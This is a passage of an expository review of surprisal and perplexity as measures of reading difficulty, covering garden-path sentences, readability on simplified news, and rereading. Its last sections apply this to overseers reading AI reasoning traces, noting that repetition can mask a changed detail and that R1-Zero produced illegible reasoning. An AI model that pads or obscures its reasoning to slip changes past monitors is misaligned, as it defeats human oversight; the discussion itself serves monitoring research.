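The remaining two constructions caused no reliable delay at this point. Readers' delays differed widely across the three garden paths, but the models' predictions overlapped. Surprisal also explained at most about half of the reliable differences between individual sentences of the same type.

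The grammatical error in "the doctors stops" delayed readers far less than the two worst garden paths did, even though no interpretation can make it correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have attributed the error to a typo or a lapse in their own memory, in which case they had no structure to rebuild.

Readers slowed down sharply on the garden-path sentences but often still kept the wrong interpretation. After the sentence about the girl and the lamb, one question was whether the girl fed the lamb. The correct answer was no, because somebody fed the lamb to her. On questions of this kind, participants answered correctly 44% of the time when "who was" was missing and 37% when the comma was missing, compared with 91% on the ordinary sentences.

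Participants had to answer a question after every sentence, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may have made them analyse the sentences more thoroughly than usual. The delays were longer than in most earlier studies, but even smaller delays would exceed the predictions, which were too low by a factor of 31 for the hardest construction.

### Giving grammar a separate weight

One possible explanation is that readers are more sensitive to grammatical structure than language models are. A model learns to predict exact words, so much of its surprisal reflects which noun or verb the writer chose. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) therefore measured how unexpected a word's grammatical role was, separately from the word itself.

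They trained LSTMs to predict both the next word and a label describing how each word combines with its neighbours. For example, verbs that take an object and verbs that don't have different labels. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/64 that the next word is a verb of the right kind, and a probability of 1/32 that such a verb is "remained". "Remained" then has a surprisal of 11 bits, 6 of them from its grammatical role. A rare noun in a place where any noun would fit could also have 11 bits, with almost none from its role.

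Arehalli and colleagues gave the two kinds of surprisal separate weights in their regression. They estimated both weights from ordinary sentences, so they could not raise the weight on grammatical surprisal to fit the garden-path delays. The predicted delays grew, but they were still only about a tenth as long as those of human readers.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) makes the more radical proposal that the delay depends on how much readers' beliefs about the sentence's structure change, whatever the words are. Levy's measure of belief change equals surprisal only because his structures include the exact words. With purely grammatical structures the two can differ, so this proposal keeps belief updating but drops surprisal as its measure.

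### Keeping fewer analyses open

People may also be more surprised than language models because they consider fewer interpretations at once. For a reader who has ruled out the interpretation that the girl was fed the lamb, "remained" doesn't fit the sentence grammatically, but the word can be merely unlikely for a model that still assigns that interpretation a small probability.

Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, found that surprisal also underpredicts such difficulties in the Maze task, but thought it might still succeed with better models, especially those that represent sentence structure explicitly. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used structural models of this kind to test the effect of keeping fewer interpretations.

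Their models, called recurrent neural network grammars, build grammatical analyses of a sentence while predicting its words. After every word, a model keeps only the most probable analyses. It calculates the probability of the next word by averaging over these analyses, weighting each by its probability. The researchers tested 20 models on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, varying the number of analyses kept from 1 to 1,000.

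An invented example shows why the number might matter. Suppose the correct analysis has a probability of 1% and gives "remained" a probability of 1/50, while the wrong analysis has the other 99% and gives the word a probability of 1/100,000. With both analyses, the surprisal of "remained" is 12.2 bits. If the program has discarded the correct one, the surprisal rises to 16.6 bits. The difference of 4.4 bits is substantial for a language model, but at 2 milliseconds per bit it adds only 9 milliseconds of reading time.

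The predicted delays were largest when the models kept between two and ten analyses of a sentence, but they were still far smaller than readers' actual delays. With only one analysis, the models often assigned the wrong analysis to the control sentences too, which shrank the predicted difference between the garden-path and control versions. Keeping few analyses also made surprisal worse at predicting reading times in ordinary sentences. If readers had a fixed memory limit, modeling it should have improved the predictions for both garden-path and ordinary sentences.

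The most informative condition removed every correct analysis of the ambiguous sentences, leaving the models with only the wrong interpretation. The predicted delays were still far shorter than the observed ones, so the shortfall doesn't depend on which interpretations the models keep. Even when the next word is ungrammatical under the only interpretation they have, the models assign it too high a probability to account for people's delays.

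Timkey, Dillon and Linzen use round figures to illustrate the gap between predicted and observed delays. Omitting "who was" delays readers by more than 300 milliseconds over the critical word and the two after it. GPT-2's surprisal rises by about 4 bits, which predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. Predicting a 300-millisecond delay would require a rise of 150 bits, which would make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable.

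### Going back to repair the sentence

Older theories attribute the delay to a second process, called reanalysis. Readers follow one interpretation, or a few, and rebuild the sentence's structure when a word doesn't fit. This rebuilding takes extra time, which need not depend on how improbable the word was.

Eye tracking can separate the two processes, but self-paced reading cannot because it doesn't let readers look back. Timkey and colleagues, including Huang, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read whole sentences from the same benchmark. They separately analysed cases where readers' eyes moved forward from the critical word and cases where they moved back.

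When readers moved forward, surprisal largely accounted for the extra time they had spent on the word, but it didn't account for how often they went back or how long they then spent rereading. This makes it less likely that the models' grammatical expectations are simply wrong, since the same surprisals predicted the slowdown fairly well when readers kept going. The pattern is also good evidence for a separate repair process, although eye movements don't directly show what a reader is doing with the sentence's structure.

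### A language model that does fit

Van Schijndel and Linzen accepted that some other language model might match human delays. But they warned that the reasoning would be circular if a researcher built a model to detect garden paths and lower the next word's probability by whatever amount was needed to fit the reading times. They recommended choosing models on other grounds, such as perplexity.

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida and colleagues showed that such a model can exist without rules written for each construction. They trained GPT-2 on part of the benchmark's reading times and tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different critical words. A training penalty kept the milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal close to the original value, so the model had to fit the reading times by changing its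 probabilities.

Before this training, GPT-2 Small predicted between 7% and 19% of the delay on the word after the critical one, depending on the type of garden path. Afterwards it predicted between 73% and 83% and put the three types in the right order. The training also carried over to other constructions. A version trained only on sentences with a missing "who was" predicted a delay of 52 milliseconds for a missing "that", up from 10 milliseconds before training. The main version also predicted reading times in three collections of ordinary text better than it had before training.

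The method could not reproduce every kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they must retrieve "the reporter" from further back. Training on such pairs captured at most 22% of this slowdown and usually worsened predictions for ordinary text.

These results counter the objection to surprisal theory that no usable set of word probabilities could produce garden-path delays. They don't show that readers' expectations match those probabilities, or that reanalysis plays no part. Cotterell proved that there is nearly always a model that fits, so finding one is weak evidence for the theory.

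These results also don't justify scoring texts with an ordinary language model. The training that brought GPT-2 Small closer to human readers raised its perplexity on Natural Stories from 53 to 80. Anyone who picks a scoring model because it predicts text well will therefore get one that underestimates the difficulty of garden-path sentences.

### What an average hides

These errors matter particularly for perplexity, because averaging spreads a local problem over the whole text. Suppose a 150-word passage takes 45 seconds to read, at 300 milliseconds per word. The table compares two ways of making it harder, assuming that each bit of surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds and a missing "who was" adds about 300 milliseconds.

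| Change to the passage | Added surprisal | Rise in perplexity | Added reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word becomes 1 bit more surprising | 150 bits | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| One sentence becomes a garden path | 4 bits | 2% | 0.3 seconds |

Both changes slow the reader by the same amount, but one doubles the perplexity and the other barely affects it. Although neither delay is long compared with 45 seconds, the garden path's delay falls on three words, and the reader is often left with the wrong meaning, which reading time doesn't measure. Readers who can look back may also reread earlier words, while a language model scores each word only once.

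Searching for words with high surprisal would not reliably find the places where garden-path sentences make readers go back. In van Schijndel and Linzen's materials, surprisals above 18 bits were especially common in the ordinary sentences. A rare noun in an easy sentence can therefore have a higher surprisal than the short, common verb that makes a reader return to the start of a garden-path sentence.

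Severe garden paths are uncommon in published prose, so they may add little error when someone uses surprisal to compare how hard two newspaper articles are to read. The error matters more if only one text repeatedly makes readers go back and reread. Average surprisal could then be nearly the same for both, because it mainly captures the effort of reading forward.

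## Simplified news articles: average surprisal as a readability score

Most reading experiments compare words within a text, but using perplexity as a readability score requires comparing whole texts. It is better to compare an article with an editor's simplified version of it than to compare articles on different subjects, because people may slow down over an unfamiliar topic however clear the writing is.

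In *Surprisal Takes It All*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to test whether texts with lower average surprisal are easier to read. They began with 180 native English speakers. The final version of the study, which *Computational Linguistics* accepted in July 2026, has 638 adult readers.

They compared average surprisal with older ways of scoring readability. One of the best known is Flesch Reading Ease, from 1948:

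reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Researchers chose the weights in most such formulas to match scores on comprehension tests. Flesch himself wrote that data on how easily adults read a passage would be far better, but that no such data existed.

These formulas may already be rough measures of surprisal. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) relates them to a model that ignores context. In one example, a school grade corresponds to about 4.6 bits per sentence. This is a difference in total surprisal, which, unlike average surprisal, grows with sentence length.

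### Two versions of each paragraph

The study used the OneStop dataset, whose texts are 30 *Guardian* articles with 162 paragraphs in total. The articles come from a website for English teachers, whose editors rewrote each one for elementary learners. The editors relied on experience instead of fixed rules. They rephrased sentences, split some and cut material.

Of the 638 participants, 360 were native English speakers. Each person read ten articles, with half of the paragraphs in the original version and half simplified. After each paragraph, they answered a multiple-choice question without being able to look back at the text. A different group of about 106 people read each version of a paragraph.

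Gruteke Klein and colleagues used three main measures of reading ease: the average total fixation duration on words that readers did not skip, the share of words they skipped, and the number of regressions per word. For each paragraph, they calculated how much each measure changed between the two versions:

change in reading ease = value for the original − value for the simplified version

change in score = score of the original − score of the simplified version

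They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of changes, and repeated this with 790 matching pairs of sentences. Because both versions report the same news, a score that only distinguished hard topics from easy ones would perform poorly.

### What simplification changed

The table shows how the editors changed the texts. The surprisals come from Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model. The perplexities and paragraph totals are calculated from the other figures.

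| | Original | Simplified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per paragraph | 119.9 | 97.1 | −19% |
| Words per sentence | 20.8 | 16.9 | −19% |
| Letters per word | 4.9 | 4.7 | −4% |
| Average surprisal | 5.01 bits | 4.77 bits | −5% |
| Perplexity | 32 | 27 | −15% |
| Total surprisal per paragraph | 601 bits | 463 bits | −23% |

The simplified articles had lower perplexity than the originals, as expected if perplexity tracks reading ease. Total fixation duration was also shorter, by 12 milliseconds per word for native readers and 32 for non-native readers. In the version of the study with 611 readers, 42% of native readers and 66% of non-native readers read the simplified texts significantly faster.

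The fall in surprisal is too small to explain these savings by itself. At Smith and Levy's slope of 3.75 milliseconds per bit, a fall of 0.24 bits should save about 0.9 milliseconds per word, less than a tenth of the 12 milliseconds that native readers saved. The comparison is rough, because total fixation duration includes rereading and Smith and Levy held word length and frequency constant. The editors also chose shorter and more common words and wrote shorter sentences. Average surprisal seems useful here mainly because it falls when editors make many other helpful changes.

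Most of the time saved comes from something that neither average surprisal nor perplexity measures. Suppose a native reader spends 300 milliseconds on each of the 120 words in an original paragraph, or 36 seconds in total. The simplified paragraph has 97 words at 288 milliseconds each, so it takes about 28 seconds. Of the 8 seconds saved, nearly 7 come from having fewer words and only about 1 from reading each word faster. (Some of the missing words carried information that the editors decided to leave out.)

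The study's correlations don't reflect this saving either, because all three eye-movement measures are averages per word. The correlations test whether a score predicts how easily people read each word, not how long they take to read the whole paragraph.

### Surprisal against formulas and prompted models

The next table shows correlations for pairs of sentences. The first three columns come from the 180 native readers in the first version of the study. The last comes from the November 2025 version, *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease*, which had 611 readers. The table gives absolute values because some scores rise with reading ease and others with difficulty.

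| Score | Total fixation duration | Skipping | Regressions | Fixations per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Average word length | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Average word frequency | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
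| Flesch–Kincaid | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| TextEvaluator | – | – | – | 0.04 |
| Lexile | – | – | – | 0.01 |
| Six prompted language models | – | – | – | 0.12 to 0.19 |

Average surprisal did best or nearly best on all four measures. Its advantage was clearest for regressions, which the formulas barely predicted. This is consistent with the finding that surprisal fails to explain rereading in garden-path sentences, because severe garden paths are rare in news articles and a correlation of 0.33 leaves about 90% of the variation in regressions unexplained.

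Counting the letters in each word worked about as well as surprisal for three of the four measures. The best traditional formulas also depend heavily on vocabulary. Coleman–Liau combines letters per word with sentence length, and changes in its score between versions correlated at about 0.9 with changes in word length. Dale–Chall uses the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Flesch–Kincaid gives more weight to sentence length and did much worse.

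Among the 611 readers, word length (0.47) and Coleman–Liau (0.45) predicted gaze duration on the first reading of a sentence better than surprisal (0.36) did. No measure exceeded 0.19 for the length of the first fixation alone. Surprisal predicted how many times people fixated on words better than how long each fixation lasted.

Lexile and TextEvaluator are commercial systems that schools and test developers use to choose texts. Lexile relies on word frequency and sentence length, while TextEvaluator's developers fitted it to human ratings. Both predicted reading ease very poorly for individual sentences. For whole paragraphs, the correlation with fixations per word was 0.16 for TextEvaluator and 0.07 for Lexile, compared with 0.44 for surprisal.

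The six prompted models, released in 2024 and 2025, include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main test, the researchers asked each model which school grade a text would suit. Whole grades may be too coarse to reflect the effect of small edits, but a 1-to-100 scale gave similar results. No model's correlation with any of the three main measures exceeded 0.29 with any of four prompts. Newer models might do better, although the researchers found that newer scoring methods were not generally better than older ones.

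They also tried measures of the load that grammar places on memory, such as the distance between related words. These had correlations near zero in most tests. News sentences may rarely strain a reader's memory enough for such measures to matter.

In the final version, with 638 readers, surprisal again tended to be the best predictor overall. Word length, word frequency and uncertainty about the next word also did well. Perplexity, which the researchers had not tested separately before, did well on paragraphs.

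### Why surprisal did better than perplexity

Average surprisal and perplexity always rank two texts in the same order of predictability, because perplexity is two to the power of average surprisal. But one pair of texts can have a larger difference in average surprisal than another pair and a smaller difference in perplexity. This matters because a score in the study had to predict the size of the change in reading. The table shows three invented pairs of sentences.

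| Pair | Average surprisal | Fall in surprisal | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from 4 to 3 bits | 1 bit | 8 |
| B | from 8 to 7 bits | 1 bit | 128 |
| C | from 8 to 7.9 bits | 0.1 bits | 17 |

If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, simplification saves the same time per word in pairs A and B, and a tenth as much in pair C. But perplexity changes 16 times as much in B as in A, and twice as much in C as in A. A few sentences with very high surprisal can therefore largely determine the correlation between perplexity and reading time. Gruteke Klein and colleagues also attribute surprisal's advantage over perplexity to the logarithmic relation between probability and reading time.

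The problem is probably smaller for paragraphs, because averages over about 100 words vary less than averages over 20, and within a narrow range perplexity rises almost linearly with surprisal. If only perplexities are available, taking their logarithms removes the distortion.

The researchers also tested a score that takes the average surprisal of the words without context and subtracts their average surprisal in context. Linguists have used it to estimate how natural a sentence sounds, since it adjusts for rare words. This adjustment is a drawback when measuring readability, because rare words slow readers down. The score did well on sentences but was less reliable overall than average surprisal alone.

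### Thirty-two scoring models

Gruteke Klein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 32 language models of 70 million to 13 billion parameters. When they ignored the pairing and tested all the sentences together, average surprisal predicted reading ease better if it came from models with higher perplexity, as in earlier studies of model size. The choice of model mattered much less when they compared the two versions of each sentence.

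The slopes below show how much the correlation with reading ease rises for each additional point of the scoring model's perplexity.

| Measure | Across different sentences | Between versions of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Total fixation duration | 0.0062 | 0.0027 |
| Skipping | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| Regressions | 0.0024 | 0.00006 (not significant) |

The models' perplexities on the OneStop texts ranged from 8 for the largest Llama-2 model to 49 for Pythia-70M. The researchers must have calculated these differently from average word surprisal, which implies a perplexity of 32 for Pythia-70M on the original texts. Based on the slopes for total fixation duration, a 40-point difference in perplexity corresponds to a difference of 0.25 in the correlation across different sentences, but only 0.11 in the correlation between versions.

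A likely reason is that some of the larger models' errors cancel out. Large models give names too little surprisal, but if the same name appears in both versions of a sentence, subtracting one score from the other removes much of that error. The error remains in comparisons between different texts.

The remaining difference could affect the ranking of readability scores. Pythia-70M has the highest perplexity of the 32 models, which puts it at the end of the range that favours surprisal. The researchers chose it because its surprisals had matched reading times well in earlier work, which included OneStop data. Among the 180 native readers, surprisal led Coleman–Liau by only 0.03 on total fixation duration, less than the 0.11 it might lose with a large scoring model. Its lead on regressions is more secure, because the choice of model made almost no difference to that measure.

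Most of the traditional formulas had higher correlations across different texts than between versions of the same text, which suggests that their scores partly reflect the topic. Pythia-70M's surprisals did about equally well in both tests.

### Perplexity and assigned reading levels

Researchers have compared readability scores with people's judgements more often than with eye movements. These judgements may be school grades, levels for language learners or choices between two texts. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) lists perplexity among the automatic metrics in use, alongside word counts and older readability formulas.

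Studies comparing perplexity with measures of readability have had mixed results. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used 4,724 excerpts for pupils in grades 3 to 12, which teachers had compared in pairs for ease. Average surprisal correlated with the resulting ease scores at −0.43, so texts with lower surprisal tended to be judged easier. In *Is neural language model perplexity related to readability?* (2020), Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues found only a weak correlation between perplexity and an automatic readability score.

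One difficulty is that perplexity depends on the scoring model's training data. *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability* (Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes an earlier method that used this dependence. Its developers trained some n-gram models on an adult encyclopedia and ordinary news, and others on an elementary encyclopedia and abridged news. They classed a text as hard if it had low perplexity under the adult models and high perplexity under the elementary ones. Low perplexity could therefore indicate a hard text or an easy one, depending on the model.

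Most current models are trained on far more ordinary prose than simplified prose, so simple wording can be unusual in their training data and therefore hard to predict. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, September 2026) cites the 2021 work for the finding that texts with a deliberately restricted vocabulary can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured the surprisal of more than 100,000 sentences from the ordinary English Wikipedia and matching ones from the Simple English edition. The simple sentences were shorter and used shorter, more common words, but their average surprisal was slightly higher, at 5.98 bits against 5.91. The researchers suggest that flaws in the collection might explain this result, since an earlier study found that about half of its simple sentences were wrongly matched or no simpler than the originals.

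Researchers can also ask a language model to judge a text, without using perplexity. Thieffry and Martinc tested five openly available models on texts that people had already assigned to levels. Their best setup used Qwen3.5-9B, which reasoned before answering and was given one example of each level. The table shows how well its ranking of the texts matched the assigned levels, where 1 is a perfect match.

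| Texts | Prompted model | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela: news rewritten for school grades | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish: news at three levels for learners | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| WeeBit: texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Average sentence length alone was the best formula on all three English collections. Newsela's editors simplify articles largely by shortening sentences, so sentence length partly reflects how they produced the levels. The eye-tracking articles came from a larger collection, OneStopEnglish. Flesch–Kincaid, which relies heavily on sentence length, matched that collection's levels fairly well (0.56) but poorly predicted where simplification changed people's eye movements.

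Thieffry and Martinc also describe a 2026 comparison by Grossman and Chen, in which prompted models, formulas and surprisal-based scores performed about equally well on average across 14 datasets. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze studied summaries that explain complex documents to non-experts. They found that most standard metrics matched human ratings poorly, while the best language model reached a correlation of 0.56.

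Prompted models thus seem better at reproducing people's judgements than at predicting eye movements. Thieffry and Martinc say their results concern assigned levels, not reading effort. People's impressions of their own reading may be unreliable too. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested a formula fitted to readers' opinions about which of two texts they had read faster, and it predicted actual reading speed less well than average word length did.

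### English news and human editors

OneStop contains only English news read by adults, so the results may not hold for children, who are the intended readers of many texts that schools score for readability. They may not hold for older people or people with reading difficulties either. Eye movements can also reflect a reader's interest in a subject or familiarity with it, although random assignment and matched content should reduce these effects.

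The results were broadly similar for native and non-native readers, but in the version with 611 readers, surprisal's correlations with skipping and regressions in sentences were 0.12 lower for non-native readers. The results also held when people saw the question before reading the paragraph, which gives them a reason to concentrate on some words and ignore others.

A more basic limit is that the study didn't test whether lowering surprisal makes a text easier to read. The editors set out to make the articles easier, and average surprisal fell as a result. Nobody rewrote a text to lower its surprisal and then checked whether people found it easier. A writer could lower the average by repeating sentences or adding stock phrases, which the editors had no reason to do. Success on human simplifications is therefore weak evidence that low perplexity would still indicate easy reading in texts optimized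 for it. The study also left out automatic simplification and simplification under strict written guidelines.

### Easier reading without better comprehension

Easier reading doesn't necessarily improve comprehension. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite three studies in which native adults read some texts substantially more easily than others but scored hardly any better on comprehension questions. One was their own study of the OneStop articles. Readers of both versions answered the same questions, so a difference in question difficulty can't have hidden an advantage for the simplified text.

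Readers may make up for difficult wording by slowing down or going back. Someone who spends 36 seconds on the original paragraph could then answer questions about it as well as someone who spends 28 seconds on the simplified one. In that case, simplification saves effort without changing what readers understand. But slowing down is not always enough, since readers of garden-path sentences slowed down sharply and still often answered wrongly.

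The tests may also miss real differences. OneStop has three questions for each paragraph, and each reader answered only one of them. A few questions can't cover everything a person might have understood, and if most native adults can answer them from either version, scores have little room to improve. Gruteke Klein and colleagues mention recall after reading as another measure that could matter.

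These findings weaken the case for using perplexity to judge whether people can understand a text. Even where average surprisal predicts reading ease, native adults may understand the easier version no better than the harder one.

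## Repeated reading and reading for an answer

In most reading experiments, people read a text once, just to understand it. Outside the laboratory, they often reread a passage or search a document for one fact. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether surprisal still predicts reading times in those situations.

### Four ways of reading the same articles

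The study used eye movements from 360 native English speakers in the OneStop dataset. Half saw a question about each paragraph before reading it, and the other half saw the question only afterwards. After ten articles, everyone reread two of them with new questions. They reread the tenth article straight away, so only three to six paragraphs separated the two readings of any paragraph. They then reread one of the first nine. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the dataset, adds that an on-screen page told participants they had read these articles before.

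Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated surprisal in two ways. In the standard way, they gave the scoring model only the earlier words of the paragraph. In the other, they also gave it what the reader had seen, as the table shows.

| Reading | What the model had seen before each word | Words analysed | Share of recorded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, question afterwards | The paragraph so far | 541,875 | 51% |
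| First, question beforehand | The question, then the paragraph so far | 474,674 | 45% |
| Second, question afterwards | The whole paragraph, then the paragraph so far | 82,357 | 39% |
| Second, question beforehand | The old question, the whole paragraph, the new question, then the paragraph so far | 58,703 | 28% |

The analysis excluded skipped words, words next to punctuation, and a few other kinds. The exclusions other than skipping affect all four rows about equally, so the falling share in the last column mostly reflects skipping. Readers looked at roughly a quarter fewer words the second time, even without a question in mind.

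The main results are for gaze duration and use Pythia-70M, which fitted these reading times best out of 30 models.

### A weaker effect, but still a straight line

With standard surprisals, reading time rose with surprisal in all four conditions. A flexible curve predicted unseen data no better than a straight line in three of them. It did only slightly better in the fourth, where people read a paragraph for the first time with a question in mind.

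However, each bit of surprisal added less reading time than in ordinary reading when people had seen the question, and even less when they had already read the text. Surprisal's fit to reading times fell in the same way, and all of these drops in fit were statistically significant.

*Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading* (Shubi and Berzak, 2023) helps explain the effect of the question. Shubi and Berzak analysed data from 269 of the OneStop readers and divided each paragraph into the part needed to answer the question and the text before and after it. The needed part averaged about 32 words out of 109. The table compares readers who had seen the question with those who had not.

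| Part of the paragraph | Change in total fixation duration per word | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the relevant part | 60 ms shorter | Weaker |
| Relevant part | No significant change | Similar |
| After the relevant part | 48 ms shorter | Weaker |

People who knew the question skimmed until they found the relevant part, read it as thoroughly as people who didn't know the question, and then skimmed the rest. They were also more likely to look back at the relevant part while reading the text after it. They spent an average of 23.1 minutes on the articles, compared with 28.9 for the other group, and answered 87% of the questions correctly on a first reading, compared with 81%. Their reading times depended heavily on which words mattered for the question, and surprisal doesn't measure a word's relevance to a question.

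In *Déjà Vu*, Meiri and Berzak (2024) found that on the second reading people fixated words for less time, skipped more of them and went back less often. GPT-2 surprisal also affected their reading times less than on the first reading. Part of the speed-up may not come from rereading, because people also read faster as the session went on, and the repeated articles always came last. Their scores still rose by about three percentage points, from 81.2% to 84.1% for those who saw the question afterwards, so inattention alone does not explain the faster second reading.

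Among those readers, surprisal had a stronger effect when they reread an article from earlier in the session than when they reread the one they had just finished. They also reread the earlier article slightly more slowly. Both results are consistent with people gradually forgetting a text's wording, although the number of articles in between made no measurable difference.

### Giving the model what the reader had seen

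If reading time depends on the reader's own expectations, a model should predict it better when given the same question or the same earlier text as the reader.

Adding the question did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.25). Adding instructions like the ones participants received, such as telling the model it would need to answer the question, did not significantly improve it either. One possible reason is that a question makes words related to the answer more predictable for the model, while people who have seen the question don't read those words faster than the surrounding text.

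Adding the earlier reading had a much larger effect and made the fit worse. Almost every word in the second copy of the paragraph had a surprisal close to zero, so the regression could barely use surprisal to distinguish easy words from hard ones. In nearly all cases, the fit was no better than with word length and frequency alone. The standard surprisals, from a model that had never seen the paragraph, predicted second readings better.

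Larger models had the same problem, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The comparison with people was somewhat unfair, because the models were given the two copies of a paragraph back to back, while people had read other text in between. But the surprisals still collapsed when Gruteke Klein and colleagues gave Pythia-70M the intervening paragraphs too.

They offer two explanations. Language models may use questions and earlier text differently from people, in which case a better model could solve the problem. Alternatively, a reader's goals and memories may affect reading time without changing how probable the words seem. For example, someone may skim an irrelevant sentence even if it is hard to predict. This second explanation would be a problem for Levy's causal bottleneck if surprisal theory is meant to explain reading times in general, but less of a problem if it covers only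 the difficulty of processing words.

### Models copy and people forget

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared human and model memory more directly. They took five passages of roughly 50 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. The 100 participants, who knew that the text would repeat, saw one word every 400 milliseconds. About every 13 words, the display stopped and participants had ten seconds to guess the next word, with the previous ten words on the screen.

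People's guesses improved modestly with each presentation. GPT-2 Small was about as accurate as they were the first time and almost perfect from then on. For one passage, the correlation between how often people guessed each word and how accurately GPT-2 predicted it fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

The researchers traced much of the difference to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text. Suppose a text contains "The children went outside to play" and later repeats "The children went outside to". When the model reaches the second "to", an induction head gives extra weight to the word that followed the first, which raises the probability of "play". In a repeated 65-word passage, the word to copy is always 64 places back. Distance makes little difference as long as the earlier text fits in the model's context, because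 the stored text doesn't fade. In GPT-2 Small, this copying appears abruptly in the sixth of twelve layers.

Vaidya and colleagues then weakened the model's memory by reducing the weight of distant words. They tuned the reduction to people's guesses on one passage and tested it on the others. In the sixth layer, this raised the model's correlation with people by about 0.2 on later presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on the first. But perplexity on ordinary, non-repeating stories rose by more than 40%, so some of GPT-2's skill at predicting ordinary text seems to depend on a memory that people lack.

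*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that making a model forget doesn't reliably improve its reading-time predictions either. Oh and Linzen consider the exact form of human-like forgetting an open question.

### What repetition does to perplexity

A passage of 100 words with 3 bits of surprisal each has 300 bits in total and a perplexity of 2³ = 8. If the passage appears twice in a row and the model predicts the second copy perfectly, that copy adds no surprisal. The total is still 300 bits, but over 200 words, so the average falls to 1.5 bits and the perplexity to about 2.8. With *k* copies in all, the perplexity is 8^(1/*k*).

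| Copies | Words | Total surprisal | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
| 6 | 600 | 300 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.4 |

Real models come close to this. Vaidya and colleagues repeated 100 random passages up to 15 times, and GPT-2's perplexity on the new copies was almost perfect after only a few repetitions. The start of a second copy is usually still surprising, because nothing yet shows that the text is repeating. If the first five words of the second copy each have a surprisal of 3 bits, the perplexity of the two copies together is 3.0 instead of 2.8.

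The second copy doubles the number of words to read. At 300 milliseconds per word, one copy takes 30 seconds. If people look at a quarter fewer words the second time, as the OneStop figures suggest, the second copy adds about 23 seconds, or somewhat less because they also spend less time on each word. Reading time therefore rises by up to three quarters, while perplexity falls by almost two thirds, from 8 to 2.8.

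Using total surprisal instead of the average would not solve this problem, because the total stays at 300 bits however often the passage appears. Scoring the two copies separately, with the first left out of the model's context for the second, gives 600 bits and a perplexity of 8. This method ignores how much easier rereading is, but it stops repetition from improving the score. It also resembles the standard surprisals that still predicted second readings in OneStop.

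### Restated steps in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces often restate earlier steps, and an overseer often reads them to find something particular, such as a mistake or a plan to cheat. Surprisal predicted reading times less well in similar conditions, when people reread a text or read it to answer a question. These results may not apply to traces, however, because the eye-tracking studies used news articles and did not require participants to follow a long argument.

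Repetition could give a tedious trace a low perplexity. Paraphrased steps would lower it less than exact copies, since induction heads rely on matching text. A reader may also need to check whether a restated step is really the same. Suppose a 100-word step is repeated with one number changed, and the new number has a surprisal of 15 bits. The change raises the perplexity of the two versions together only from 2.8 to 3.0, and a reader who skims the repeated text could easily miss it. The surprisal of the changed number would be a much better warning than the average.

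An overseer's aim also affects how they read. Someone looking for one fact, such as which file an AI agent deleted, might skim most of a trace as the OneStop readers skimmed paragraphs, and surprisal would then do little to predict where they spend their time. Checking every step for errors is more like proofreading. Shubi and Berzak cite experiments in which proofreaders fixated words for longer than ordinary readers did and slowed down more on rare words. When the errors were real words used in the wrong place, proofreaders also responded more strongly to predictability. Surprisal could therefore affect reading time more for an overseer checking for errors than it does in ordinary reading.

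## Illegible reasoning traces in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ

The reading experiments all used text that people wrote for other people, but reasoning traces may not be meant for anyone to read. When training rewards only correct final answers, a trace's wording doesn't affect its reward. For example, a trace that solves a chemistry problem in clear English gets the same reward as one that reaches the same answer in a mixture of English, Chinese and stray words. Training therefore tends to reinforce the wording of both, including the stray words.

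The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero in this way. According to a discussion of the essay *the unintelligibility is ours*, some of R1-Zero's reasoning was illegible, so DeepSeek gave the model's successor, R1, extra training on human reasoning. Researchers have disagreed about how well that worked.

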